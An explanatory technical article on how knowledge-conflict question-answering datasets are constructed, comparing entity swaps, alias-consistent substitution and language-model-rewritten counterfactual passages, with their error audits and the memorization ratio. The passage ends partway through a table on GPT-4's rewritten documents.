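# Entity swaps and coherently rewritten passages in knowledge-conflict data

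## What a knowledge-conflict passage tests, and why its wording matters

A language model can answer a factual question from its parametric knowledge, which is what it stored in its weights during training, or from a passage placed before the question. Many question-answering systems combine the two. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches documents for the model to read before it answers, so that it need not rely on outdated facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training data describe Argentina as the reigning football world champions. After the 2026 final, a line in the prompt reporting Spain's victory should override that. But a model that always follows its prompt will also follow a planted falsehood, so the source of an answer matters for both accuracy and security.

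In ordinary use, a model's answer does not show whether it came from the passage or from the model's weights. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, give the example of asking whom the United States fought in the First World War, with a passage about the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. A model that answers "Germany" may have read the passage or ignored it, and asking more questions of this kind would not settle which. They therefore replace "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan". If the model then answers "Taiwan", the answer almost certainly came from the passage, whereas "Germany" would almost certainly have come from the weights. This is a knowledge conflict, a case in which the passage supports a different answer from the one the model gives from memory.

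A test item therefore consists of a question, the original answer (Germany), the counterfactual answer (Taiwan), and a passage that supports the counterfactual answer. Longpre and colleagues write an ordinary item as (q, a, c), for question, answer and passage, and its counterfactual version as (q, a′, c′).

### Asking first without the passage

The answer "Taiwan" contradicts the historical record, but it may not contradict what a particular model has stored. Researchers have to check this for each model, and the direct way is to ask the question without a passage. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, call a fact known if the model answers correctly without a passage and unknown if it does not. They point out that when a fact is unknown, an altered passage need not conflict with the model's memory and may even agree with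 it. For example, if a model has wrongly stored Sydney as the capital of Australia, a passage changed from Canberra to Sydney matches its memory.

Longpre and colleagues used a looser filter. They kept items that a model answered correctly when given the original passage, which it can do by reading alone, without having memorized the answer. Their figures suggest how much this could matter. A model trained on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people had typed into a search engine, answered from memory rather than from the passage in 29.5% of the decided cases on the training questions, but in only 1.5% on questions whose answers never occurred in the training set. The lower figure may mean that the model attends closely to its passage, but it may equally mean that the model had no stored answer that conflicted with the passage.

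Fouilhé and colleagues resolved the same ambiguity by also testing recall without a conflict. They gave 31 models one-line conflicts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question, and covered several other relations. Without the conflicting line, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors. So although smaller models almost never gave a book's correct author once the prompt named a different one, this doesn't show that they were following the context over their own knowledge. For capitals and official languages, models above 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the answers without a conflict, so the context did compete with what they had memorised. *FIDES* (2026), which builds conflict data for retrieval systems, removes questions that the model fails without a passage. Insufficient prior knowledge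 accounts for 38% of its rejections, more than any other reason.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) does not require a model's memory to be correct. Xie, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models the questions in PopQA, a dataset drawn from the knowledge base Wikidata, and discarded only the replies of "Unknown". They kept the wrong answers, reasoning that these are stored in the weights too. This puts many wrong answers in the data. ChatGPT was right on 44.6% of the questions, wrong on 44.4% and gave no answer on 11.0%, while Llama2-7B was wrong on 75.9%. They then showed each model its own recollection as evidence and dropped the items on which its answer changed, since a memory that changed so easily was probably never firm. This removed between 2.3% and 16.6% of the PopQA items, depending on the model. A passage in the resulting data can contradict a model's memory and be true,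 although in most datasets the conflicting passages are false. For example, one model answered that Martin Ransohoff produced *The Cardinal*, and the conflicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

### The memorization ratio

Once the items are in place, the usual summary of a model's behaviour is the memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced. With $n_o$ for the number of original answers and $n_c$ for the number of counterfactual answers that the model gives when it sees the altered passages, the ratio is

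$$M_R = \frac{n_o}{n_o + n_c}$$

and a lower value means that the model leaned more on the passage. Answers that are neither original nor counterfactual appear nowhere in the formula. Context reliance, by contrast, is the share of all conflict items on which the model gives the answer its passage supports, so those stray answers count against it.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly without a passage, and researchers build a conflict passage for each of those 800 questions in three different wordings.

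| Version | Original | Counterfactual | Neither | Memorization ratio | Context reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 480 | 160 | 160/640 = 0.25 | 480/800 = 60% |
| B | 80 | 240 | 480 | 80/320 = 0.25 | 240/800 = 30% |
| C | 160 | 240 | 400 | 160/400 = 0.40 | 240/800 = 30% |

Versions A and B have the same ratio, though the model followed the passage twice as often under A. The model gave the original answer equally often under A and C, but 240 answers went from counterfactual to neither under C, perhaps because its wording was garbled. This raised the ratio from 0.25 to 0.40, which somebody might misreport as the model becoming more stubborn. The no-passage step also affects the ratio. If the researchers had kept the 200 questions that the model could not answer from memory, and it had followed the passage on 180 of them and given some third answer on the rest, the ratio for version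 A would have fallen from 0.25 to 160/820, or about 0.20, with no change in how the model handles a real conflict.

Stray answers, which match neither the original answer nor the substituted one, are common in practice. The Natural Questions model of Longpre and colleagues rarely gave the substituted answer more than half of the time and gave the original at most 20% of the time, so usually about 30% or more of its answers were stray. Extractive models, which can only copy a span from the passage, had a ratio close to zero because the original name was no longer there to copy. Yet at least 15% of their answers were stray, on questions they had answered correctly before the substitution. Some of this is an artefact of scoring. When Longpre and colleagues read 40 stray answers from their ordinary substitutions, they found 3 variants of the original answer and 5 of the substituted one ("Amsterdam"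 for "New Amsterdam") that exact matching had rejected. Almost half of the 40 were inventions with no basis in the passage.

Several later studies account for these answers. Xie and colleagues made the task multiple choice, with "Uncertain" as a third option alongside the two competing answers. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) reports the share of "unknown" replies next to the memorization ratio. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, report all three outcomes as shares of the total. For Llama2-7B, the averages over six datasets are 1.6% retained, 77.0% correctly updated and 21.3% neither. The memorization ratio for those figures would be about 0.02, but it would exclude about a fifth of the answers.

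There are further limits that better bookkeeping does not remove. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, object that the ratio boils a model down to one number and only applies where passage and memory disagree. A low value also fails to distinguish a firmly held answer that the passage overturned from a hesitant one that almost any passage would have displaced. They propose a persuasion score for each individual passage, which compares the model's whole distribution of probabilities over possible answers with and without that passage:

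$$\psi(c, q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A \mid c, q)\,\|\,p(A \mid q)\big)$$

Here A stands for the answer and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is zero when the passage changes nothing and positive when it causes any shift, including one towards a wrong third answer. It therefore complements a count of answers but does not replace one.

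The wording of the question also affects the results. Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the phrasing around a fixed conflict statement and saw the share of memorised answers move by as much as 95 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-14B (their abstract gives 80 as the maximum). Ratios from different studies are therefore hardly comparable unless the prompts match, and a fair comparison of two kinds of passage has to use the same model, questions and prompt. Counting answers also leaves out whatever else the model writes. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) also uses a second model to check whether the first one mentioned the contradiction in its justification or reasoning, on items that all the tested models had repeatedly answered correctly from memory.

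### When every false passage is an edited one

Making a passage that supports a counterfactual answer leaves traces in the text. Xie and colleagues give an example in which "London" has replaced "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, but the same sentence goes on to mention the Washington Monument. That mention is a leftover fact, a statement that still fits only the original answer. Broken grammar can also reveal an edit, as can a name that seems out of place in its sentence or, in text written by a language model, a recognisable habit of style. An edit signal is any feature that lets a reader, a classifier or a probe tell an edited passage from an unedited one, regardless of whether the passage is true.

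The basic confound in knowledge-conflict data is that the false passages are also the edited ones. Suppose a classifier separates 500 untouched encyclopedia passages, which are true, from 500 copies with a swapped name, which are false, with 95% accuracy. It may have compared each passage with stored facts, or it may have detected that swapped names fit their surroundings badly. We can't tell which from the accuracy, because the same 500 passages are both false and edited. Separating the two explanations requires passages where the labels differ, such as edited passages that remain true.

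A passage's wording affects how published results are interpreted. *FastMem* (2024) reports that models have higher perplexity on a name-swapped version of Natural Questions than on the original, meaning that they assign the swapped text a lower probability, and takes this as proof that the original facts belong to the models' parametric knowledge. The facts may well belong to it, but a name swap can also make a passage improbable to a model that could not have answered the question. For example, one of the substituted passages of Longpre and colleagues has the fashion designer Mary Quant guarding the gates of heaven.

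The same doubt applies to work on models' internal states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text, to test what information they carry. High accuracy means that the information can be read from the activations, but as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, it doesn't mean that the model uses it. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate passages that contradicted a model's memory from passages that supported it. The probes reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers of Llama3-8B, and the researchers concluded that the model registers the conflict internally. Their main dataset, NQSwap, is based on the substitutions of Longpre and colleagues, so the contradicting passages are the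 swapped ones, and a probe that responded to ill-fitting names would also do well. They found the same rise and fall in accuracy across the layers of Llama2-7B on the data of Xie and colleagues, where a language model had written both the supporting and the contradicting passages. That is better evidence, because a probe can't tell the two apart by whether a machine wrote them. It is still not decisive, because the model wrote one passage from memory and made up the other on request, and the two may differ in tone.

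An experiment on a related problem shows how much such a confound can contribute. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted facts in a model's weights by training it on documents written by another model, then trained probes to tell false statements from true ones. They implanted 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones so that the probe could not succeed by detecting "syntheticness". When they left out the implanted true facts, some of the plausible false ones became easier to detect, presumably because the probe was partly detecting synthetic origin rather than falsehood. Their synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, a difference that swapping names would not introduce.

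Editing a passage can change a model's answers even when the edit introduces no falsehood. Longpre and colleagues ran a control, here called an alias swap, in which they replaced the answer with another name for the same entity, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The passage therefore stayed true and created no conflict. On items the model had previously answered correctly, at least 15% of its answers after the swap were neither of the two names. Of the 40 such answers they inspected, 40% were other variants of the correct name, but the edit had apparently disrupted the rest.

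### Three ways of making the passage

Researchers make conflict passages in three main ways. Entity substitution replaces only exact matches of the answer's name with another name. Alias-consistent substitution also changes the replaced entity's short forms, other names and pronouns, but not the facts around it. *COFFEQA* (2026) prompts a language model to do roughly this. In the third, a language model writes a passage that agrees with the counterfactual answer throughout, either by revising an existing text (coherent rewriting) or by composing one from scratch (a generated counterfactual passage).

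Entity swaps and coherently rewritten passages both raise the questions of how easily a reader, classifier or probe can recognise the passage as edited, whether or not it is true, and how much the method of construction changes the model's reliance on context. Xie and colleagues suspect that the answers are connected. They argue that word-level edits produce incoherent passages, which a model may easily detect and therefore disregard. If so, the incoherence would partly explain earlier findings that models stick to their stored answers. This connection needs separate evidence, because a model may follow an obviously edited passage, or reject a seamless one if the stored fact is too well established. Slocum and colleagues add a similar caveat about their probes, noting that a model can represent a false fact differently from a true one without disbelieving it.

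## How entity substitution works and what errors it leaves

Entity substitution is the most popular way to build a knowledge conflict, according to the survey by Shaier and colleagues. A program can carry out the whole process, and the false passage stays almost word for word the same as the true one. Longpre and colleagues' 2021 procedure is the usual template, and pipelines from 2026 still adapt it.

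### From a question to a swapped passage

Entity substitution starts from a dataset that pairs each question with an answer and a passage containing it. A named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names, dates and quantities in text and classifies them, labels each answer by type. Longpre and colleagues keep a question only if its answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. An entity linker then matches the answer to its Wikidata entry, which provides the entity's other names and its popularity. Finally, the procedure selects a replacement and substitutes it for every occurrence of the answer in the passage.

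Recording the type helps keep the sentence readable. A sentence about declaring war on Germany still works with "Taiwan", because both are locations, but not with "September". Five types are rather coarse, though. In one of Longpre and colleagues' altered passages, the United States has "1000 sq metres farmers" instead of 3.2 million, presumably because both answers counted as numbers. Longpre and colleagues suggest using finer types to improve the passages.

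Later pipelines often choose the replacement differently. Shaier and colleagues blank out the answer and have DistilBERT, a small language model that fills gaps in text, propose up to ten substitutes, so the new word at least fits the surrounding words. They discard questions whose passage only paraphrases the answer, because there is no string to blank out. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), a language model proposes a false answer of the same type, and a program replaces every occurrence of the original answer in both titles and text. The same model then answers the question from each version, and the pipeline keeps the pair only if the model gives the original answer from the original passage and the false answer from the altered one. This removes passages that no longer answer the question, but it only weakly tests whether the other sentences agree with the new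 answer, because a model can take the new name from the opening sentence and ignore the rest.

### Four policies for choosing the replacement

Longpre and colleagues describe four policies and illustrate them all with the same example, a question about whom you meet at the gates of heaven. The original answer is Saint Peter.

Corpus substitution replaces the original answer with a random answer of the same type from another question in the same dataset. This is the ordinary kind of entity swap, and it produced the passage in which Mary Quant guards the gates. Type-swap substitution draws from the same pool but requires a different type, so the passage might name the United Nations as the guard. Its passages are deliberately nonsensical, to test a model's robustness or common sense.

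Popularity substitution draws a name, such as John Wayne, from all Wikidata entities of the right type whose Wikipedia pages had a chosen number of monthly views, as estimated for October 2019. Researchers can then put a famous or an obscure name into the same sentence and compare the results. The fourth policy, the alias swap, replaces a name with another from Wikidata's list of aliases for the same entity.

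### What the human graders checked

Longpre and colleagues themselves graded 80 to 100 Natural Questions examples for each kind of passage. For fluency, they judged whether the new name was a grammatical replacement in its passage. For correctness, they read the question and the passage, highlighted the words that answered the question, and then compared those words with the substituted answer.

| Passage | Fluency | Correctness |
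|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 91% |
| Same-type swap from the corpus | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity swap | 98% | 87% |
| Alias swap | 86% | 80% |
| Type swap | 16% | not graded |

Even on untouched passages, the graders' answer differed from the dataset's in 9% of cases, so the same-type swap lowered correctness by about 9 points rather than 18. The samples are small enough that a figure like 84% has a margin of error of seven or eight points either way, so the results for same-type and alias swaps are indistinguishable. But the 14-point gap in fluency between same-type swaps and original passages is too large to be due to chance.

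Popularity swaps were as fluent as the originals, but probably not because of popularity itself. Longpre and colleagues used this policy only for people in their experiments, and one person's name can usually replace another's. If the graded sample was also limited to people, it left out organisations and quantities, where a same-type swap goes wrong more easily.

The alias swaps did worse than one might expect, since another name for the same person should fit the passage. Errors by the entity linker may be part of the reason. One printed passage begins "The His Airness River is a 251-kilometre long river", and the question is what lies east of the River Jordan. "His Airness" is a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan. Presumably the linker mistook the answer, the country of Jordan, for the player, and the program then also replaced "Jordan" in the river's name with the nickname.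 Such errors matter when researchers use alias swaps to measure the effect of editing alone.

The graders' two questions didn't cover the rest of the passage. A sentence that names Mary Quant as the guard of the gates of heaven is grammatical, and a reader looking for the guard will highlight her name, so the passage can pass both checks. The 84% therefore measures how well a new name fits its slot, but doesn't show how many of the passages contradict themselves two sentences later.

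### What an exact swap leaves behind

The errors are easiest to see in a short passage. This one is true:

> *Pride and Prejudice* is a novel by Jane Austen that came out in 1813. Austen had finished an early version by 1797, and her father offered it to a London publisher, who turned it down. When the book appeared she was living in Chawton with her mother and her sister Cassandra.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the program draws Charles Dickens as the replacement. It searches for "Jane Austen", finds one match and produces:

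> *Pride and Prejudice* is a novel by Charles Dickens that came out in 1813. Austen had finished an early version by 1797, and her father offered it to a London publisher, who turned it down. When the book appeared she was living in Chawton with her mother and her sister Cassandra.

Even a reader who has never heard of either novelist can tell that something is wrong, because someone named Austen, whom the passage never introduces, has written an early version of Dickens's book. Anyone who knows that Dickens was born in February 1812 will also notice that he was a baby when the novel came out.

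The surviving surname also makes the measurement unreliable. A model that answers "Austen" may have read the name in the second sentence, but the answer would be counted as coming from memory, or as stray if the scoring requires "Jane Austen" in full. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* acknowledges a similar problem. In that study, models see evidence for one answer next to reasoning that ends in another. If the edited evidence still implies the original answer, a model can seem to rely on the outdated reasoning more than it does.

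*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) reports that a manual check of NQ-Swap found swapped passages that still contained words from the original answer, such as surnames. The researchers added a filter for these remnants and replaced 39 questions.

Substitution errors fall into five groups, which differ in what a reader needs in order to notice them. The table illustrates them with variations on the Austen passage.

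| Error | Example | What gives it away | Does alias-consistent substitution remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type or broken grammar | "a novel by the United Nations" | The sentence itself | No |
| Replacement inside another name | "the Jane Austen Society" becomes "the Charles Dickens Society" | Often nothing, sometimes common sense | No, and it may add cases |
| Unchanged short name | "Austen had finished an early version" | The neighbouring sentences | Yes |
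| Stale pronoun | "her father", with Dickens as the author | The neighbouring sentences and the new name's usual gender | Yes |
| Leftover fact | 1797, Chawton, Cassandra | Knowledge about the two people | No |

### Faithfulness-QA

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses exact swaps to create 99,094 conflict items from two reading-comprehension datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, to train models to follow their context. An AI research agent carried out the project and drafted the paper under human supervision. The program replaces every occurrence of the original entity, ignoring capitalisation, with one of the same type from a bank of 76,953 entities collected from SQuAD's Wikipedia passages. It could use 56.7% of the 174,640 starting questions. In 64.0% of the rejected cases, the entity recogniser had found no name that matched the answer, so questions with descriptive or yes-or-no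 answers are largely missing from the data.

Ju and colleagues say that their program does not update pronouns or abbreviated names that refer to the replaced entity. They expect "subtle semantic inconsistencies in a minority of samples" but report that an audit of 200 samples showed no impact. The audit could not have detected these inconsistencies, because it only checked automatically that the new name was in the passage, the old one was gone, the text had changed, and the passage was between half and twice its original length. All 200 samples passed all four checks, but so would the Dickens passage above, which still contains "Austen" and "her". Ju and colleagues concede that the checks don't cover grammar or naturalness.

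The sample further weakens the audit because all 200 passages came from SQuAD, where the median passage is 701 characters long and 19.9% of the replaced entities are people. In the TriviaQA half, the median is 1,581 characters and 45.7% are people. Surnames and pronouns should be more common there, since a longer text about a person has more chances to mention them again. The size of the "minority" is therefore still unknown.

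The examples in Ju and colleagues' paper show some of the other errors. In one altered passage, the actor David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois" instead of Chicago. The program also replaced "Chicago" inside another name, turning the Chicago White Sox into the Amritsar White Sox. In a second example, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to Kiyomori, presumably the Japanese military leader Taira no Kiyomori, who died in 1181. Ju and colleagues present this as exactly the kind of conflict they want, and it may work for testing whether a model will override its memory. But the date 1858 is left over from the original passage, and a model could reject the altered passage because of it without remembering who Bernadette Soubirous was. The third example is about the currency of the Maldives, and the new answer is Sri Lanka. The passage labeled as modified still reads "the Maldives", perhaps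 because of a slip in preparing the table.

### Changing every form of the name

Alias-consistent substitution is meant to remove short names and pronouns left over from the original entity. It requires a list of the forms the original name can take, with a counterpart for each. "Jane Austen" becomes "Charles Dickens", and "Austen" becomes "Dickens" rather than the full name, because a text that repeats the full name in every sentence looks odd.

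Pronouns are harder, since "her" in a passage about Austen may refer to someone else. If the passage went on to describe Cassandra and her drawings, that "her" would have to stay. Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing and grouping them. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build databases of facts from text, gives the example of a group containing "Peter Udo", "the sax player", "the Nigerian saxophonist" and "he".

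After identifying which pronouns to change, the program has to make them agree with the new name. In English this takes some grammatical analysis, because "her" becomes "his" in "her father" but "him" in "a publisher wrote to her". Drawing a replacement of the same gender avoids the problem, but this requires gender labels, and Longpre and colleagues recorded only that an answer was a person.

With all of this in place, the passage reads:

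> *Pride and Prejudice* is a novel by Charles Dickens that came out in 1813. Dickens had finished an early version by 1797, and his father offered it to a London publisher, who turned it down. When the book appeared he was living in Chawton with his mother and his sister Cassandra.

The wording no longer shows that the passage was edited. It describes a man who drafts a novel, fails to sell it and publishes it sixteen years later. A reader would have to know Dickens's biography to notice that he finishes the draft about fifteen years before his birth, and that he had no sister named Cassandra.

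The consistent substitution also makes the passage false in more places. After the exact swap, only the first sentence was false, because the others were still about Austen and true of her. Now they are all about Dickens, who neither wrote the early version nor lived in Chawton. Consistent names remove signs of editing that any reader could see, but they add errors that readers who know the facts can notice. Language models are trained on a good deal of text about Dickens, so the second version may not be harder for them to recognise as edited than the first.

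Choosing the replacement more carefully would avoid some of these errors. Maria Edgeworth, for example, was a well-known novelist of 45 when *Pride and Prejudice* appeared, so her name would fit the passage's pronouns and dates. The references to Chawton and Cassandra would still be wrong. Correcting them requires changing the facts around the name, which is what coherent rewriting does.

The boundary between the two methods is slightly blurred. "The Nigerian saxophonist" refers to Peter Udo and also states his nationality and instrument. If the replacement is a Norwegian pianist, a program that keeps the phrase produces leftover facts, but one that changes it is already rewriting facts.

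### Datasets that update the other names

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used rule-based entity substitution to build ConFiQA, a dataset with three parts of 6,000 items each. They started with facts from Wikidata, such as that the film *Gully Boy* comes from India, and asked GPT-4 for a description of about 100 words that mentions the fact accurately. A program then replaced the entity, along with its aliases and derived forms, so that "Indian" became "American". They generated the true text first because a language model asked for a false one may ignore or contradict the false fact. The finished passages may carry traces of GPT-4's style as well as of the swap.

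Swapping an entity can leave behind facts that don't fit the new one, although Bi and colleagues say these replacements "ensure semantic and logical coherence". In their own example, *Gully Boy* becomes "a 2019 American Hindi-language musical drama film", but the action still takes place in Mumbai. A list of aliases cannot catch such leftover facts.

The same passage contains an error that an exact swap would not have made. The original describes the film as set in the streets of Mumbai, but the altered version reads "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai". IN is the two-letter country code for India. If the alias list included this code and the program ignored case, it would have matched the preposition "in" as the country's name. A longer alias list catches more short forms but is also more likely to match ordinary words.

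A language model is less likely to make that mistake. *COFFEQA* instructs the model to replace the answer and "grammatically-dependent references to it", and to leave everything else unchanged. A model that follows these instructions should handle "his" and "him" correctly, but it should also keep 1797 and Cassandra, so leftover facts are part of the design. The instructions also ask for a passage that "unambiguously" supports the new answer, which the model can't produce if it has to keep a fact that clearly points to the old one.

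### Counting the errors that remain

The most informative audit examines swaps that fall between the two methods. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) uses them to test whether small models decline to answer when the passage is misleading. The swapping program replaces the answer throughout, removes shorter names made up of words from the full one, and corrects "a" and "an", but it does not update pronouns. It also skips difficult passages, such as those where a word of six or more letters from the answer appears in the possessive (for example, "Austen's"). These and other conditions left 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions require two passages.

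One person then read 200 of the altered passages and sorted them into three classes. "Fluent" passages read naturally and contain no hint of the original answer. "Borderline" passages are slightly awkward or contain such a hint, and "broken" passages are plainly incoherent.

| Class | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 61 | 57 | 118 (59%) |
| Borderline | 29 | 27 | 56 (28%) |
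| Broken | 10 | 16 | 26 (13%) |

Two in five passages still had a visible defect after all the filtering. In one, the Republic of Indonesia is in conflict with Samuel Adams Brewery, which replaced the Dutch Empire. In another, a conviction precedes the crime because the program shifted the year. Among organisations, 41% of the swaps were broken, compared with 9 to 10% for people and locations. Setiawan attributes this difference to the breadth of the organisation label, which covers companies, sports teams and political bodies. The difference also fits the suspicion that Longpre and colleagues' popularity swaps scored so well because they involved only people.

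Some of the borderline passages still contain short forms of the original name. In one, Linda Warren replaces the American football coach Don Shula, but the next sentence begins "Shula retired". The program should have removed "Shula", since it is one of the words in the full name. In another, the National Broadcasting Company becomes "the Pakistan Navy (NBC)". An automatic search missed these errors because it looked for each original answer as a whole string, and it found none in the 532 passages.

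Even the 59% is probably too high. In one passage that Setiawan gives as an example of the fluent class, Jaime Jarrín, a baseball commentator, takes office as the 14th President of India on 25 July 2017. The grammar is fine and no part of Ram Nath Kovind's name remains, but the office and the date identify him uniquely. By the written definition this is a hint at the original answer, so the passage should have been graded borderline at best. There was also only one grader, so we can't know how often a second would have disagreed.

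*MisleadQA* (2026), which also gives models misleading texts, reports better results on a narrower test. Six annotators from the research group checked the texts for problems such as unintended edits, remaining expressions of the original answer and broken grammar. Two annotators reviewed each item, and both approved 149 of the 150. They assumed the source facts were correct and checked only whether the texts followed the intended construction.

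No published audit seems to count leftover facts or stale pronouns separately. Setiawan's borderline class mixes them with surviving surnames and awkward phrasing. Stale pronouns would be easy to count because a grader needs only the passage. To count leftover facts, the grader would have to look up every statement around the new name and decide whether it could be true of the new entity. This would be slow for long passages and sometimes impossible for obscure ones.

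## How language models write coherent counterfactual passages

A string-matching program can't correct facts about the original entity that remain after a swap, because it has no record of which dates, places and relatives belong to whom. Language models have often learned these details, and since 2023 researchers have used the models to write conflict passages.

### Revising a passage or inventing one

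The language model receives the original when it rewrites a passage coherently, but when it generates a new counterfactual passage, it receives only a claim, such as "Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*".

When a model rewrites an existing passage, researchers can compare the result with the source to see what the model changed, kept and dropped. However, the model may leave in facts from the source that no longer fit. Generating a passage without a source avoids this problem, but leaves researchers without a matching true version. Any true passage they compare it with will probably differ in length and detail as well as in truth.

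A passage written by a language model can still be incoherent. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023), the model under test writes about 50 words on an entity from memory, and a program then replaces one name in that text with another of the same type. The result is an ordinary entity swap, much like the ConFiQA description that moved *Gully Boy* to America, so a study that sorted passages by whether a model wrote them would wrongly count it as coherent.

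### From a remembered answer to an invented passage

Xie and colleagues' pipeline generates passages from scratch. One of their PopQA items, about Vivaldi's opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, shows how it works.

Xie and colleagues first ask the model under test who composed the opera, and instruct it to answer in one paragraph and give its reasons in a second. The model answers Antonio Vivaldi and adds that the opera premiered in Venice in 1714. They count the second paragraph as part of the model's memory because the name alone is only the conclusion. They tried ten wordings of the instruction and kept the one that gave the most stable results.

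The pipeline next chooses the counterfactual answer. PopQA stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, in this case the opera, "composer" and Vivaldi. The pipeline draws the replacement from the objects of the same relation, so one composer replaces another. This is a closer match than the broad type "person" that Longpre and colleagues used. A filter excludes any name that the dataset accepts as correct. Here the pipeline drew Yasunori Mitsuda, a video game composer, and a template turned his name into a one-sentence claim. If the model's own answer is wrong, the pipeline uses the true answer instead, so some of the conflicting passages are true. For the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, a second dataset, it uses the opposite answer.

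ChatGPT then receives the claim, without the paragraph about Vivaldi, and writes a short piece of evidence for it. The prompt allows invented content but requires the result to be "as realistic as possible". In the passage ChatGPT wrote, the opera director Davide Livermore approaches Mitsuda, who spends several months studying Italian opera, and the work premieres at La Scala in Milan in 2019. The passage changes the date and city as well as the composer, and a reader unfamiliar with the opera would find nothing odd.

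An item is kept only if it passes two checks. First, an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, must find that the language model's own paragraph supports its answer and that ChatGPT's passage supports the counterfactual answer. Xie and colleagues compared the entailment model's judgments with their own on 200 examples and found it 99% accurate. Second, the language model must keep its answer after it is shown its own paragraph.

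The table gives the number of PopQA questions left after each step for three of the eight models.

| Step | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 14,267 | 14,267 | 14,267 |
| Usable answer without a passage | 12,435 | 14,194 | 14,219 |
| Model's own paragraph supports its answer | 9,359 | 11,776 | 9,177 |
| Same answer after seeing that paragraph | 8,920 | 11,437 | 7,624 |
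| ChatGPT's passage supports the counterfactual answer | 7,949 | 9,544 | 3,787 |
| Share kept | 56% | 67% | 27% |

Most of the questions removed for ChatGPT were dropped for reasons unrelated to the counterfactual passages. It gave no usable answer to 1,832 questions, and for another 3,076 its supporting paragraph did not support its answer. The counterfactual passage step removed only 971 questions for ChatGPT, but 3,837 for Vicuna-33B, half of those that remained. The reason for this gap is unclear, since ChatGPT wrote the counterfactual passages for both models. The models are therefore tested on different sets of questions, which may partly explain a difference in their context reliance.

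### How filtering changes the conflicts

The entailment check favours passages that state the false answer outright. Suppose ChatGPT had written that Mitsuda "worked on the music" for the opera's 2019 production. This suggests that he composed it, but he might only have arranged Vivaldi's score, so an entailment model would probably reject the passage. It would probably also reject one that credited Mitsuda "according to some accounts". Such wording is common in ordinary writing and is a good reason to rely less on a passage. High context reliance on the passages that survive therefore doesn't show how the model being tested would treat a vaguer source.

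The checks on memory have the opposite effect, because the answers that pass them should be harder to override. *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, which also uses generated documents, is stricter still, drawing five answers from each of five models before it accepts an item. The filtered conflicts are therefore easier in one respect and harder in another, and researchers would have to test the discarded items too to find out which effect is larger.

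A passage can pass the entailment check and still be incoherent. One passage in the final data claims that snow is black, then explains in the next sentence that its crystals reflect all colours equally, "resulting in a white appearance". Xie and colleagues don't score coherence separately. They infer it partly from how readily models accepted the passages, so using coherence to explain that acceptance would be circular.

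Later pipelines sometimes use a language model to do the checking. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), GPT-4o generates a false answer and a supporting "background reference" in the same session, and a fresh GPT-4o session checks whether the two are consistent. It passed 97.9% of the free-form items and 95.5% of the true-or-false ones, and all 29,000 finished items cost $77.83. The low price helps explain the method's popularity. The pass rates are limited evidence of quality, because a model may miss its own errors.

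### How GPT-4 rewrote documents for MacNoise

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) used coherent rewriting rather than generation. They wanted to train question-answering systems to recognise false documents among retrieved ones, and began with the entity swaps of Longpre and colleagues. They had three objections to these swaps. The new name may not fit the surrounding text, as when Patrick Denham founds the lingerie company Victoria's Secret with "his wife Gaye Raymond". They found such mismatches in 27.5% of the swapped documents they sampled. A swap also produces only one sort of false text, whereas a real document might deny the correct answer or offer several. Occasionally the replacement is another name for the same person, such as Mark Twain for Samuel Clemens, so the document stays true. The researchers worried that a system trained on swapped documents would learn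 to spot these flaws instead of judging the content.

Their dataset, MacNoise, starts from the same retrieved documents. The prompt describes the language model as a "novel writing AI" and supplies a question, a document and the accepted answers. The model has to rewrite the document so that the question has a different answer, keep the length similar and leave out the original answer. If it can't leave that answer out, it has to make sure the new text no longer supports it. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training documents and GPT-4 wrote the evaluation documents.

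Each source document therefore has both a swapped and a rewritten version, which makes MacNoise more useful for comparing methods than passages without a source. The two versions don't match perfectly, because the language model generated its own false answers. The founder of Victoria's Secret is Patrick Denham in the swapped version but John Thompson in the rewritten one, and one name might be more plausible to a model than the other.

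Hong and colleagues read 146 of GPT-4's rewritten documents and sorted them by how much had changed.

| Kind of change | Share |
|---|---|
| New answer with minor edits around it | 45.2% |
| New name that fits its context, little else changed | 24.0% |
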